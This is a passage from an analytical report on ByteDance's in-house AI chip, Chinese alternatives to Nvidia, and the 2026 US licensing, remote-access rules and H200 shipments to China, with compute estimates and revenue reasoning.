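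TechNode reports that the chip reached tape-out in 2026 but performed below expectations, and that the team is developing a successor. TechNode's summary doesn't give ByteDance's expectations or indicate whether the hardware or the software was at fault. Shi Yunfeng, who joined ByteDance in 2018 and leads its teams for AI chips and data processing units (chips that handle network and storage traffic), has submitted his resignation and is handing over his work. The summary gives no reason for his resignation, so his leaving is only weak evidence of trouble in the project.

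LatePost's account, as TechNode gives it, mentions neither SeedChip nor Samsung, and no other known report says that the two chips are the same. They probably are, since both are accelerators that ByteDance designed for its own workloads and both were at about the same stage in 2026. The timing is tight, however, because a chip that taped out in January could have produced samples by the end of March only if everything went quickly. The Chinese word for tape-out, *liupian*, often covers the trial production run as well, so LatePost may have meant chips that came back from the foundry in 2026, from a design ByteDance sent off in 2025.

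LatePost's account is also the best evidence that ByteDance received samples, since engineers normally discover a performance shortfall after tape-out by testing real chips. It doesn't show when the samples arrived or which foundry made them. 鲍 wrote in June that early SeedChips were already deployed in volume and that several designs had worked on the first attempt, but named no source. Those claims are hard to reconcile with a chip that performed poorly enough to need a successor. ByteDance may have put a small number into service, or 鲍 may have confused SeedChip with one of the company's other chips.

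The successor may have a different design. The Information reported, citing three people, that ByteDance was developing an inference chip similar to those of Groq, a US chip designer. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in fast memory on the processor, so they don't need HBM. ByteDance was also working with InnoStar, a Chinese startup, to build InnoStar's memory technology into the chip. Such a design could avoid the HBM shortage and the US controls on HBM, but on-chip memory holds so little that a large model has to be spread over many chips. It isn't known whether this is the successor that LatePost described or a separate project.

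ByteDance has continued to look for custom chips from other companies. In October it was in advanced talks to buy data centre chips from MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (杨, 2026), which summarises the same Bloomberg report, adds that ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest ASIC customer after Google's parent, Alphabet. ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, about three times its preliminary plan. Even if it had made all 100,000 SeedChips on time, they would have been far fewer than the millions of chips it had reportedly agreed to buy from Qualcomm.

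## Other ways Chinese tech companies are cutting their use of US chips

Besides designing their own chips, Chinese internet companies buy from Huawei, Cambricon and smaller Chinese chipmakers, and adapt their models to run on that hardware. They also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which avoids the limits on imports but keeps them dependent on Nvidia. In November 2026 the US government restricted these rentals. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance then began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to four people quoted in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

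### What each route leaves in place

Most of the large companies combine several of these routes.

| Route | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Own chip, made abroad | Nvidia's chips, prices and software | Foreign foundry and memory; US export rules; sometimes a US design partner |
| Own chip, made in China | The same, plus foreign foundries | Scarce Chinese factory capacity; foreign chipmaking equipment |
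| Chips from Chinese chipmakers | Nvidia and US licences for finished chips | The same factories, or foreign foundries; the supplier's software |
| Models adapted to Chinese chips | CUDA; the amount of hardware each answer needs | The supply of Chinese chips |
| Renting abroad | Chinese import permission | Nvidia's chips; CUDA; US rules on foreign data centres |

If Samsung made ByteDance's chip with help from Qualcomm, ByteDance would need fewer Nvidia chips. But China would be no closer to self-sufficiency, because the US government could still block the chip. Even Chinese foundries rely on American, Dutch and Japanese equipment.

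### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba is well ahead of ByteDance in developing its own accelerators. Its chip design unit, T-Head, unveiled the Zhenwu 810E in January 2026. The chip has 96 gigabytes of HBM2e, the same capacity as Nvidia's original H20 but an older type of memory, and exchanges data with other chips at up to 700 gigabytes per second. Alibaba said at the time that it was running several clusters of more than 10,000 of these chips, and that over 400 customers had used them, including the power company State Grid and the carmaker XPeng. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, was already using T-Head chips in 2025.

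Alibaba's current chip is the Zhenwu M890, which it has offered since August in supernodes, groups of chips with links fast enough for them to work as one large machine. Chief executive Eddie Wu said on Alibaba's November earnings call that the M890 supernodes were now in large-scale commercial use. Alibaba plans to start mass production of the next chip, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027, and Wu said it would have three times the M890's computing power. It will have 216 gigabytes of memory, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026). That is about 50% more than the H200 has. A third chip, the J900, is due in 2028. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) gives 2027 instead, but the call transcript and TMTPost's summary of the call both give 2028.

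Wu also said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Qwen is Alibaba's main model family, and its latest large model, Qwen4 Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, so this training could be a much harder test of Chinese hardware than anything ByteDance has described. Wu did not say in the prepared remarks how many chips Alibaba was using or whether it was using them for all of the training.

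Alibaba still can't make enough chips. Wu told analysts that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected" (Yicai Global, *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, 2026), but on the same call he said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, a market newsletter, adds that growth in Alibaba's AI cloud business could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% until the company's own chips ship. Both of Wu's statements can be true if the chips are improving quickly but factories can't yet make as many as Alibaba needs.

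Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Alibaba was preparing T-Head for a stock market listing, after a restructuring that would give employees part of the company. A listing would raise money for chip development. It might also make Alibaba's cloud competitors more willing to buy T-Head's chips, since they have little reason to buy from a unit that Alibaba fully controls.

### Baidu's Kunlunxin

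Baidu began developing its own chips earlier than Alibaba or ByteDance. In 2019, Samsung, the foundry that ByteDance approached in 2026, agreed to make Baidu's first Kunlun accelerator on a 14-nanometre process. The chip could perform up to 260 trillion operations per second, had a memory bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second and used 150 watts. Baidu later moved the chip business into a separate company, Kunlunxin, but kept control of it.

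In April 2025 Baidu announced that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of Kunlunxin's P800 chips. It said the cluster could train several models at once, each with hundreds of billions of parameters. The cluster had almost a third as many chips as ByteDance's 2026 production target for SeedChip, and Baidu intended it for training as well as inference. Later that year Kunlunxin won a share of China Mobile's server orders worth more than 1 billion yuan, which gave it a large customer outside Baidu.

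Baidu announced its next two chips in November 2025. The M100, for large-scale inference, was due in early 2026, and the M300, for training and running very large models, was due in early 2027. Baidu also planned supernodes of 256 and then 512 chips. Its chip unit, Kunlunxin, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026. Baidu intended to keep it as a subsidiary afterwards.

Outside sales help pay for Kunlunxin's chip designs and reveal faults that Baidu's own workloads might not. ByteDance has no outside buyers, so it must recover the full cost of its chip through its own cost savings.

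### Tencent's suppliers

Tencent relies more on other companies' chips. It announced an inference chip called Zixiao in 2021, but Huawei was its largest Chinese supplier of AI chips in 2026, and one of Reuters' sources expects it to remain so in 2027. Tencent has also invested in Enflame, a Shanghai chipmaker, and may order more from it. Buying chips costs Tencent less than designing every generation itself and lets it switch suppliers if one falls behind, but it has to compete with other customers for Huawei's output.

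Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters. Two sources said it was considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. If the 30 billion yuan covers that whole budget, the shift could be worth 15 billion yuan, or about $2.2 billion. AsiaOne reports that Tencent would move most of the rest if it lost all access to Nvidia.

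Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had not decided on final amounts by early December, because they were waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce its new rules, so some of the money could still go to Nvidia.

### ByteDance's orders from Chinese chipmakers

ByteDance's best-documented purchase is from Iluvatar CoreX, one of several Chinese chipmakers much smaller than Huawei. Liu (2026), in the South China Morning Post, cites two people who said in June that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar processors at a favourable price. A week later, Chen reported a plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips. This is probably the same deal, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice.

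An order of 50,000 chips is half the 100,000 that ByteDance reportedly wanted to make for itself in 2026, but only about 5% of its reported stock of almost a million H20s and other weaker Nvidia chips. The comparison with SeedChip is a poor guide to computing power, since an Iluvatar chip may be faster or slower than ByteDance's design. But Iluvatar already had a product to sell, while ByteDance's chip fell short of expectations after tape-out, so Iluvatar may have supplied more of ByteDance's new inference capacity in 2026 than SeedChip did.

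Huawei and Cambricon are more established suppliers. Two of Reuters' sources said ByteDance plans to keep buying from both in 2027 and to spend more on its own chips, but they gave no order sizes. ByteDance was also talking to a few other Chinese chipmakers in June. Liu cites analysts who put Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the same group as Iluvatar.

ByteDance has some bargaining power with small suppliers, because an order of this size can transform a company like Iluvatar. But each supplier's chips need their own kernels and compiler, so splitting 100,000 chips among four suppliers takes much more engineering work than buying them all from one. ByteDance can reduce this work by giving each type of chip a narrow job, as it has done with different Nvidia chips.

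### Adapting models to slower chips

Developers can partly make up for the weakness of Chinese chips by changing their models and software. In late November DeepSeek published new code for Huawei's Ascend 950. The code speeds up attention, the part of a model that works out which earlier tokens matter for the current one. 吕 reports that it reaches up to 425 trillion operations per second during prefill, or 98.5% of the chip's peak.

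Those two figures imply a peak of about 431 trillion, so DeepSeek had removed nearly all the waste from this operation. But if the measurement used 16-bit numbers, an H200 would still be faster at half its peak of 989.5 trillion. CITIC Securities, a Chinese brokerage that 吕 quotes, similarly thinks Chinese chips are going from merely usable to good to use but still perform worse than advanced foreign hardware.

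MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, changed the model itself. Its new M4 model runs on the Ascend 950DT and on Alibaba's M890 supernodes. MiniMax cut the key-value cache per token to a quarter of its size in the previous version, then moved most of the cache from scarce HBM to solid-state drives. If a similar cut worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model discussed earlier, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation would shrink from 43 gigabytes to about 11. MiniMax says prefill is now about 4.5 times as fast as before and decode is eight times as fast.

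These gains may not favour Chinese chips for long, because a smaller cache also lets an Nvidia chip serve more users. But adapting models to Huawei's chips does reduce dependence on CUDA. Once DeepSeek or MiniMax has published its work adapting a model, other companies can run that model on the same chips with much less effort.

### Seed-OSS and training on Chinese chips

Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training (the stage after pre-training) at ByteDance, said at a scholarship ceremony in December 2026 that the company had pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese chips. In the text of the speech published by the Seed team, he did not name the chip or say how many the team had used.

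The statement is still good evidence that Chinese chips can complete a real pre-training run. Such a run is hard on hardware because one failed chip or network link can halt all the others, and a Sina Finance post on the speech argues that Chinese chips have now moved beyond the demonstration stage. The size of the models matters, though. Seed-OSS, which ByteDance released in August 2025, has 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computation needed for pre-training is:

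Operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Seed-OSS this gives about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H200s running at 40% of their peak speed could do the work in about 11 weeks. If a Chinese chip were half as fast in practice, ByteDance would need 2,000 of them to finish in the same time, which is well within its means.

TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes reported plans for a model with about 140 times as many parameters as Seed-OSS. It would probably use only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Suppose it used 250 billion and ByteDance trained it on 100 trillion tokens, half of what Zhu thinks the leading foreign labs may use. Training would then take almost 60 times as much computation as Seed-OSS. The chips would have to stay synchronized across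 a much bigger cluster, where failures are more frequent and slow links delay training more.

Zhu himself was cautious, saying that Chinese chips "may" provide crucial support for large-scale training in future and admitting that ByteDance was well behind the leading labs. He spoke less than three weeks after the US government restricted rentals abroad, when ByteDance had a reason to show it had alternatives.

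"Chinese chip" can also mean one that a Chinese company designed but a foreign foundry made, like the Huawei chips with TSMC dies. Seed-OSS is therefore evidence that Chinese designs can handle training, but not that Chinese factories could supply the chips for a much larger run.

### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

ByteDance and Alibaba have used Nvidia chips outside China for their most important models. eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance trained Doubao, and Alibaba trained Qwen, in Southeast Asian data centres. Chips rented abroad don't have to pass Chinese customs, engineers can keep using CUDA, and the data centre may have newer Nvidia chips than the US government allows into China.

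When Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips from foreign firms, Nvidia's sales in China fall, but Chinese companies still use its chips. If a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance, Nvidia presumably counts the sale as Malaysian, since it now assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. Nvidia's reported China revenue therefore understates how much of its business depends on Chinese demand.

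The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the controls on physical shipments. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to about 758 H200s.

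With 758 H200s, ByteDance could pre-train a model like Seed-OSS in about 100 days. The job almost 60 times as large would take about 16 years. Renting 758 chips from each of several data centres would not get around the limit, because the rule adds together sites that share work over a network, and the sites would have to share work to train one model.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is a qualifying US-headquartered company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick judged these five countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted elsewhere. Morrison Foerster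 also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems. This could help ByteDance run TikTok's recommendations abroad, but presumably wouldn't cover training Doubao.

Within weeks, the rule had put Z.AI, a Chinese AI startup, behind schedule on its next main model. Its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the gap between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Chinese chips had been ready to replace Nvidia's in large training runs, losing the rented chips would have done much less damage.

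### Market shares and the limits on production

Chinese chipmakers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to eWeek, which cites the research firm IDC. The Sina Finance post reports a UBS Securities estimate that Chinese companies shipped about 1.7 million AI chips that year. If IDC and UBS counted the same way, the whole market was about 4.1 million chips, and Nvidia supplied about 2.3 million of them.

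Nvidia's share has probably fallen since then. The company sold many H20s in China before the April 2025 restrictions, but by June 2026 it had delivered no H200s there, although about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy them. A share based on the number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, because an inexpensive inference chip counts as much as one that can train a large model.

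UBS expects Chinese shipments to pass 10 million a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 43% a year. Demand is strong enough to support that growth. On 20 November, China Mobile opened a tender for 52,160 AI accelerators, about 2.5 times as many as in its previous tender and slightly more than ByteDance's reported Iluvatar order. China Telecom was seeking 5,248 AI servers and related equipment for up to 25.8 billion yuan ($3.8 billion). Internet companies have to compete with these state-owned buyers for the same chips.

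The main obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC and Samsung use to print the smallest features on a chip. It has to print some layers in several passes with older equipment, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The US controls on HBM add to the difficulty.

The November rule also made it harder for Chinese companies to use foreign foundries, because it narrowed the ways a foundry can show that a Chinese company's chip is weak enough to make without a licence. TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are much too old for a competitive accelerator. ByteDance may no longer be able to have Samsung make and package a small chip without a licence. If so, its plan to spend more on its own chips in 2027 could depend on a US licence,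 on a partner such as Qualcomm counting as the designer, or on capacity at a Chinese foundry.

Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. The companies would have less reason to cut back if they could replace every blocked Nvidia chip with a Chinese one. For now, some of the money they had set aside for Nvidia will probably go unspent.

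## H200 permits, deliveries and revenue after February 2026

Nvidia sold H200s to China in 2026, but few are known to have reached the mainland, and the sales lasted only a few months. In the quarter to 25 October, the company earned $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. The US government had licensed far more chips than the Chinese government let in.

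A chip could have a US licence without Chinese permission, and Nvidia could count a sale before the chip reached a mainland data centre. The table therefore lists these stages separately.

| Stage | All Chinese buyers | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| US licences granted by 11 May | 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips | 75,000 Nvidia and 75,000 AMD chips |
| Chinese permission, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training | Included, but no public figure |
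| Deliveries by early November | About 10,000 H200s each for several internet companies | Probably about 10,000 H200s |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | No public figure |

### What the US government licensed

Reuters reported in May that the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s. The quantities became public on 19 November, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals as 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

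Companies asked for 3,444,160 chips and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals came from 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026. They covered AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, so the approved total is not all Nvidia chips.

The committee's press release names Alibaba and Tencent but not ByteDance. ByteDance's figures are in the accompanying BIS tables, which EconoTimes summarises in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

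| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total for these buyers | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The AMD chips for ByteDance and Tencent were for their wholly owned subsidiaries. EconoTimes does not list the buyers of another 307,868 approved chips, so Nvidia's licences covered between 272,000 and about 580,000 chips.

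Seven of these approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips. Nvidia had applied in December to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, so BIS probably set a ceiling of 75,000 for each supplier and buyer.

A ceiling of that size would have ruled out ByteDance's original plan. The company's reported budget would have paid for about 520,000 H200s. Its Nvidia licence covered 14% of that number, at a cost of about $2 billion. BIS may have approved more after 11 May, but even double the licensed number would have left ByteDance well short and given it good reason to look for other chips.

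AMD's licence gave ByteDance one alternative to Nvidia. If ByteDance used MI325Xs for inference, SeedChip might have replaced some AMD sales instead of Nvidia sales.

### What the Chinese government allowed

In January, Chinese ministries reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, that they could get permission for limited quantities. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the summary of that report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a republished Reuters article.

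The permission was for chips to train AI models. For inference, officials wanted companies to give priority to Chinese processors.

If ByteDance could import H200s only for training, SeedChip would not displace any of them, because it is an inference chip. In the earlier estimate, q (the chance that ByteDance would otherwise have bought and received H200s for the work) would be close to zero. Nvidia's lost H200 sales would then also be close to zero, however many SeedChips ByteDance made. Companies might have used some H200s for inference anyway, since officials would find it hard to check what each chip was doing.

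Reuters attributed the import limits to the Chinese government's reluctance to depend more on US technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both explanations fit the split between training and inference, because Chinese chips were closer to being good enough for inference than for training.

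Prices inside China suggest that companies still wanted far more H200s than they could get. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Nobody reported a sale at that price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that on 21 October a mainland university published a procurement result for two H200s at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each, more than twice what Nvidia reportedly charged. The difference presumably went to intermediaries rather than to Nvidia.

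### What reached China

Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China by June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few".

ByteDance and Tencent were among the first to receive H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that the Chinese government had loosened its import block, but that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. In November a Reuters source said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months. ByteDance and Tencent were probably two of them, which would put their combined deliveries at about 20,000.

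Ten thousand chips would be 13% of the number allowed under ByteDance's US licence for Nvidia chips. By the earlier estimate, they could still pre-train a model the size of Seed-OSS in about eight days, but the much larger model that ByteDance is reportedly planning could take more than a year.

Far more H200s were in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 were in storage there because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so running all 600,000 at full power would take 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Companies therefore could not simply have run the chips in Hong Kong instead of importing them.

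The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the licence records. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so Nvidia needed licences for chips it sent there. By 11 May it had licences for at most about 580,000 chips, and BIS had marked the approved transactions in its tables as not yet shipped. Nvidia also described its H200 shipments as "limited", which doesn't fit well with 600,000 chips. BIS may have approved more chips later, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stock. Some of the chips may also have reached Hong Kong without a licence.

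Three people told Reuters that other H200s entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they gave no quantities. If a reseller first bought a chip for use in another country, Nvidia would have no reason to report it as a sale to China. Mainland data centres could therefore hold more H200s than either the permits or Nvidia's accounts imply.

### What Nvidia earned

In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to 25 October, assuming none would come from data centre computing in China. Nvidia kept this assumption even though it had already shipped the first H200s there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

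Nvidia beat its forecast, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Colette Kress, the finance chief and at the time also interim chief executive, told analysts that sales of licensed Hopper data centre products to China had brought in $2.4 billion. That was 2.1% of total revenue and less than a third of the amount by which Nvidia beat the midpoint of its forecast. It was about half of what the H20 had earned in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government restricted that chip.

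If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25% US tariff on $2.4 billion of them would have come to about $600 million.

The revenue implies more chips than the reported deliveries. At an illustrative $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s, almost five times the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent probably received. A higher price can't explain the difference, because Nvidia would have had to charge $120,000 a chip. There are three more plausible explanations:

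- **Sales in Hong Kong.** Companies normally record revenue when the customer takes control of the goods. If Chinese customers took control of their chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia could have counted the sales while the chips waited for import approval.
- **Later deliveries.** The quarter continued for two months after the August reports. If ten companies had received about 10,000 chips each by the end of it, the total would be 100,000, but Reuters' source mentioned only "several" internet companies.
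- **Other products.** Kress's figure was for licensed Hopper products, which could include H20s and complete systems as well as H200 chips.

Sales in Hong Kong probably account for much of the gap, because Tom's Hardware had reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay there. Reuters mentioned both the stockpile and the $2.4 billion in November but did not connect them. The Hong Kong explanation covers only a small part of the stockpile. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have brought in $15 billion, so if the estimate is right, Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sold.

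The H200 may also have been a small part of Nvidia's business with Chinese customers. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue, but does not give the period. If the figure covers the same quarter, these customers spent about $11 billion, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. More than 75% of the $11 billion would then have gone to products other than licensed Hopper chips.

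Graphics cards could explain some of that spending. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export limits. Their combined list price was more than $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 a card. An order is not revenue, and large buyers may pay less than the list price, but this order was worth far more than Nvidia's H200 sales. If ByteDance wanted its share of the cards for inference, the RTX Pro 5500 would be SeedChip's main Nvidia competitor inside the company. The earlier estimate, which used the H200, would then leave out the sales Nvidia was most likely to lose.

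### Why shipments stopped

On the 17 November earnings call, Kress said only that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that the company's forecast included none. Nvidia gave no reason for the halt. Kress did not say whether it was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried the Reuters report.

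Two days later, Nvidia told reporters that licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. It added that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not say the conditions were the cause.

Nvidia also announced on 17 November that it had set up a board committee to oversee export controls, national security policy and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported from Bloomberg. In Technopolis News's interpretation, Nvidia preferred to lose the revenue rather than keep testing the US government's patience, but neither Kress nor Jones gave this as the reason.

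The halt made little difference to Nvidia's forecast. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reprints the company's revenue outlook of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, which again included no data centre computing revenue from China. Another $2.4 billion of H200 sales would have been less than the $3.9 billion margin of error on either side.

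### The rules of 16 November

The day before the earnings call, BIS issued the interim final rule on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. It presumably took effect on 19 November, because the 90-day grace period for existing data centres runs from that date. An interim final rule applies before the agency has considered public comments, and the agency can later revise the rule in response to them.

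The rule requires a licence for advanced US chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, but only above the threshold of about 758 H200s. Technopolis News describes it as a ban. Smaller rentals remain possible, although a data centre operator may prefer to turn away Chinese customers rather than track how much computing power they use. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, expects some data centres to have to certify that they serve no Chinese customers, and thinks others may turn to Nvidia's competitors.

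The new rule doesn't cover H200s that Nvidia sends directly to China. The Commerce Department said on 19 November that it still decided on those shipments under the January rule. The new rule therefore would not have prevented Nvidia from continuing to ship under its existing licences.

According to Inquisitr, BIS told reporters that Treasury and National Security Council officials had written the rule and directed the work on it. An agency would not normally describe its own rule this way, and the statement suggests that pressure for stricter controls came from elsewhere in the government.

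Nvidia has much more revenue at stake in data centres abroad than it did in H200 sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, or 10% to 14% of a year's data centre revenue at the October quarter's pace. H200 sales to China of $2.4 billion a quarter would total $9.6 billion a year.

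Kress said that total revenue would not suffer, because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. She and Jefferies could both be right as long as Nvidia can't make enough chips, since it could sell elsewhere the chips it would have sold to a data centre in Malaysia. The lost sales would reduce total revenue once supply caught up with demand. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that Nvidia had done nothing to ease concerns about its sales to Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI developers.

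### The dispute over the licences

Critics of the H200 policy got their first detailed evidence from the records. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr, which cites Bloomberg Law. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China. His percentage matches those four companies' share of the approvals, 272,000 out of 879,868, but nobody has published a breakdown of what each company received.

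Mast also alleged that two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fake and might be fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that their offices were empty and that they had links to companies under US sanctions. Neither company replied to CNBC's request for comment. Being named in an application doesn't prove that BIS approved a sale to either company, and Mast's criticism of the agency was conditional ("if BIS approved"). The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

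Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved advanced chips for China "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, disagreed, because the agency had approved only about one chip in four. He called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

The approval rate is weak evidence of careful review. Companies that expect a cut have a reason to request more chips than they need, and a ceiling of 75,000 chips would reduce the total even if BIS had not checked any particular buyer. Rasgon's point about size applies better to Nvidia's revenue than to security, since 10,000 H200s are a trivial sale for Nvidia but a useful training cluster for ByteDance.

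Nvidia said its H200 shipments were legal and that BIS had authorised them. EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed the company in an investigation into whether its advanced chips reached China and whether it misled investors.

### Nvidia's leadership and the questions from Congress

Jensen Huang had lobbied for the H200 policy for months. In April he said on a podcast that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He resigned as chief executive on 12 November, before Kress announced the halt, amid allegations that raised questions about national security.

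The same day, the chairmen of three House committees asked Huang, Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to appear before Congress, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). On 17 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) announced that Huang and Teter had agreed to give transcribed interviews. Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee.

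On 23 November Nvidia announced that Huang was again its president, chief executive and a member of its board. The board's vote was unanimous, and it said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). On 2 December he appeared at Nvidia's conference in Washington, hours after members of Congress had questioned him in private (Betz, 2026, *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*).

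Huang, who advocates selling to China, is back in charge of Nvidia, but he can't restore those sales alone. Nvidia could use its US licences again only while BIS left them in place, and Congress is now watching how Nvidia and BIS handle the sales. The Chinese government would also have to approve imports on a scale it had refused up to early November. At that time, buyers were paying more than twice Nvidia's price for the few H200s they could find.
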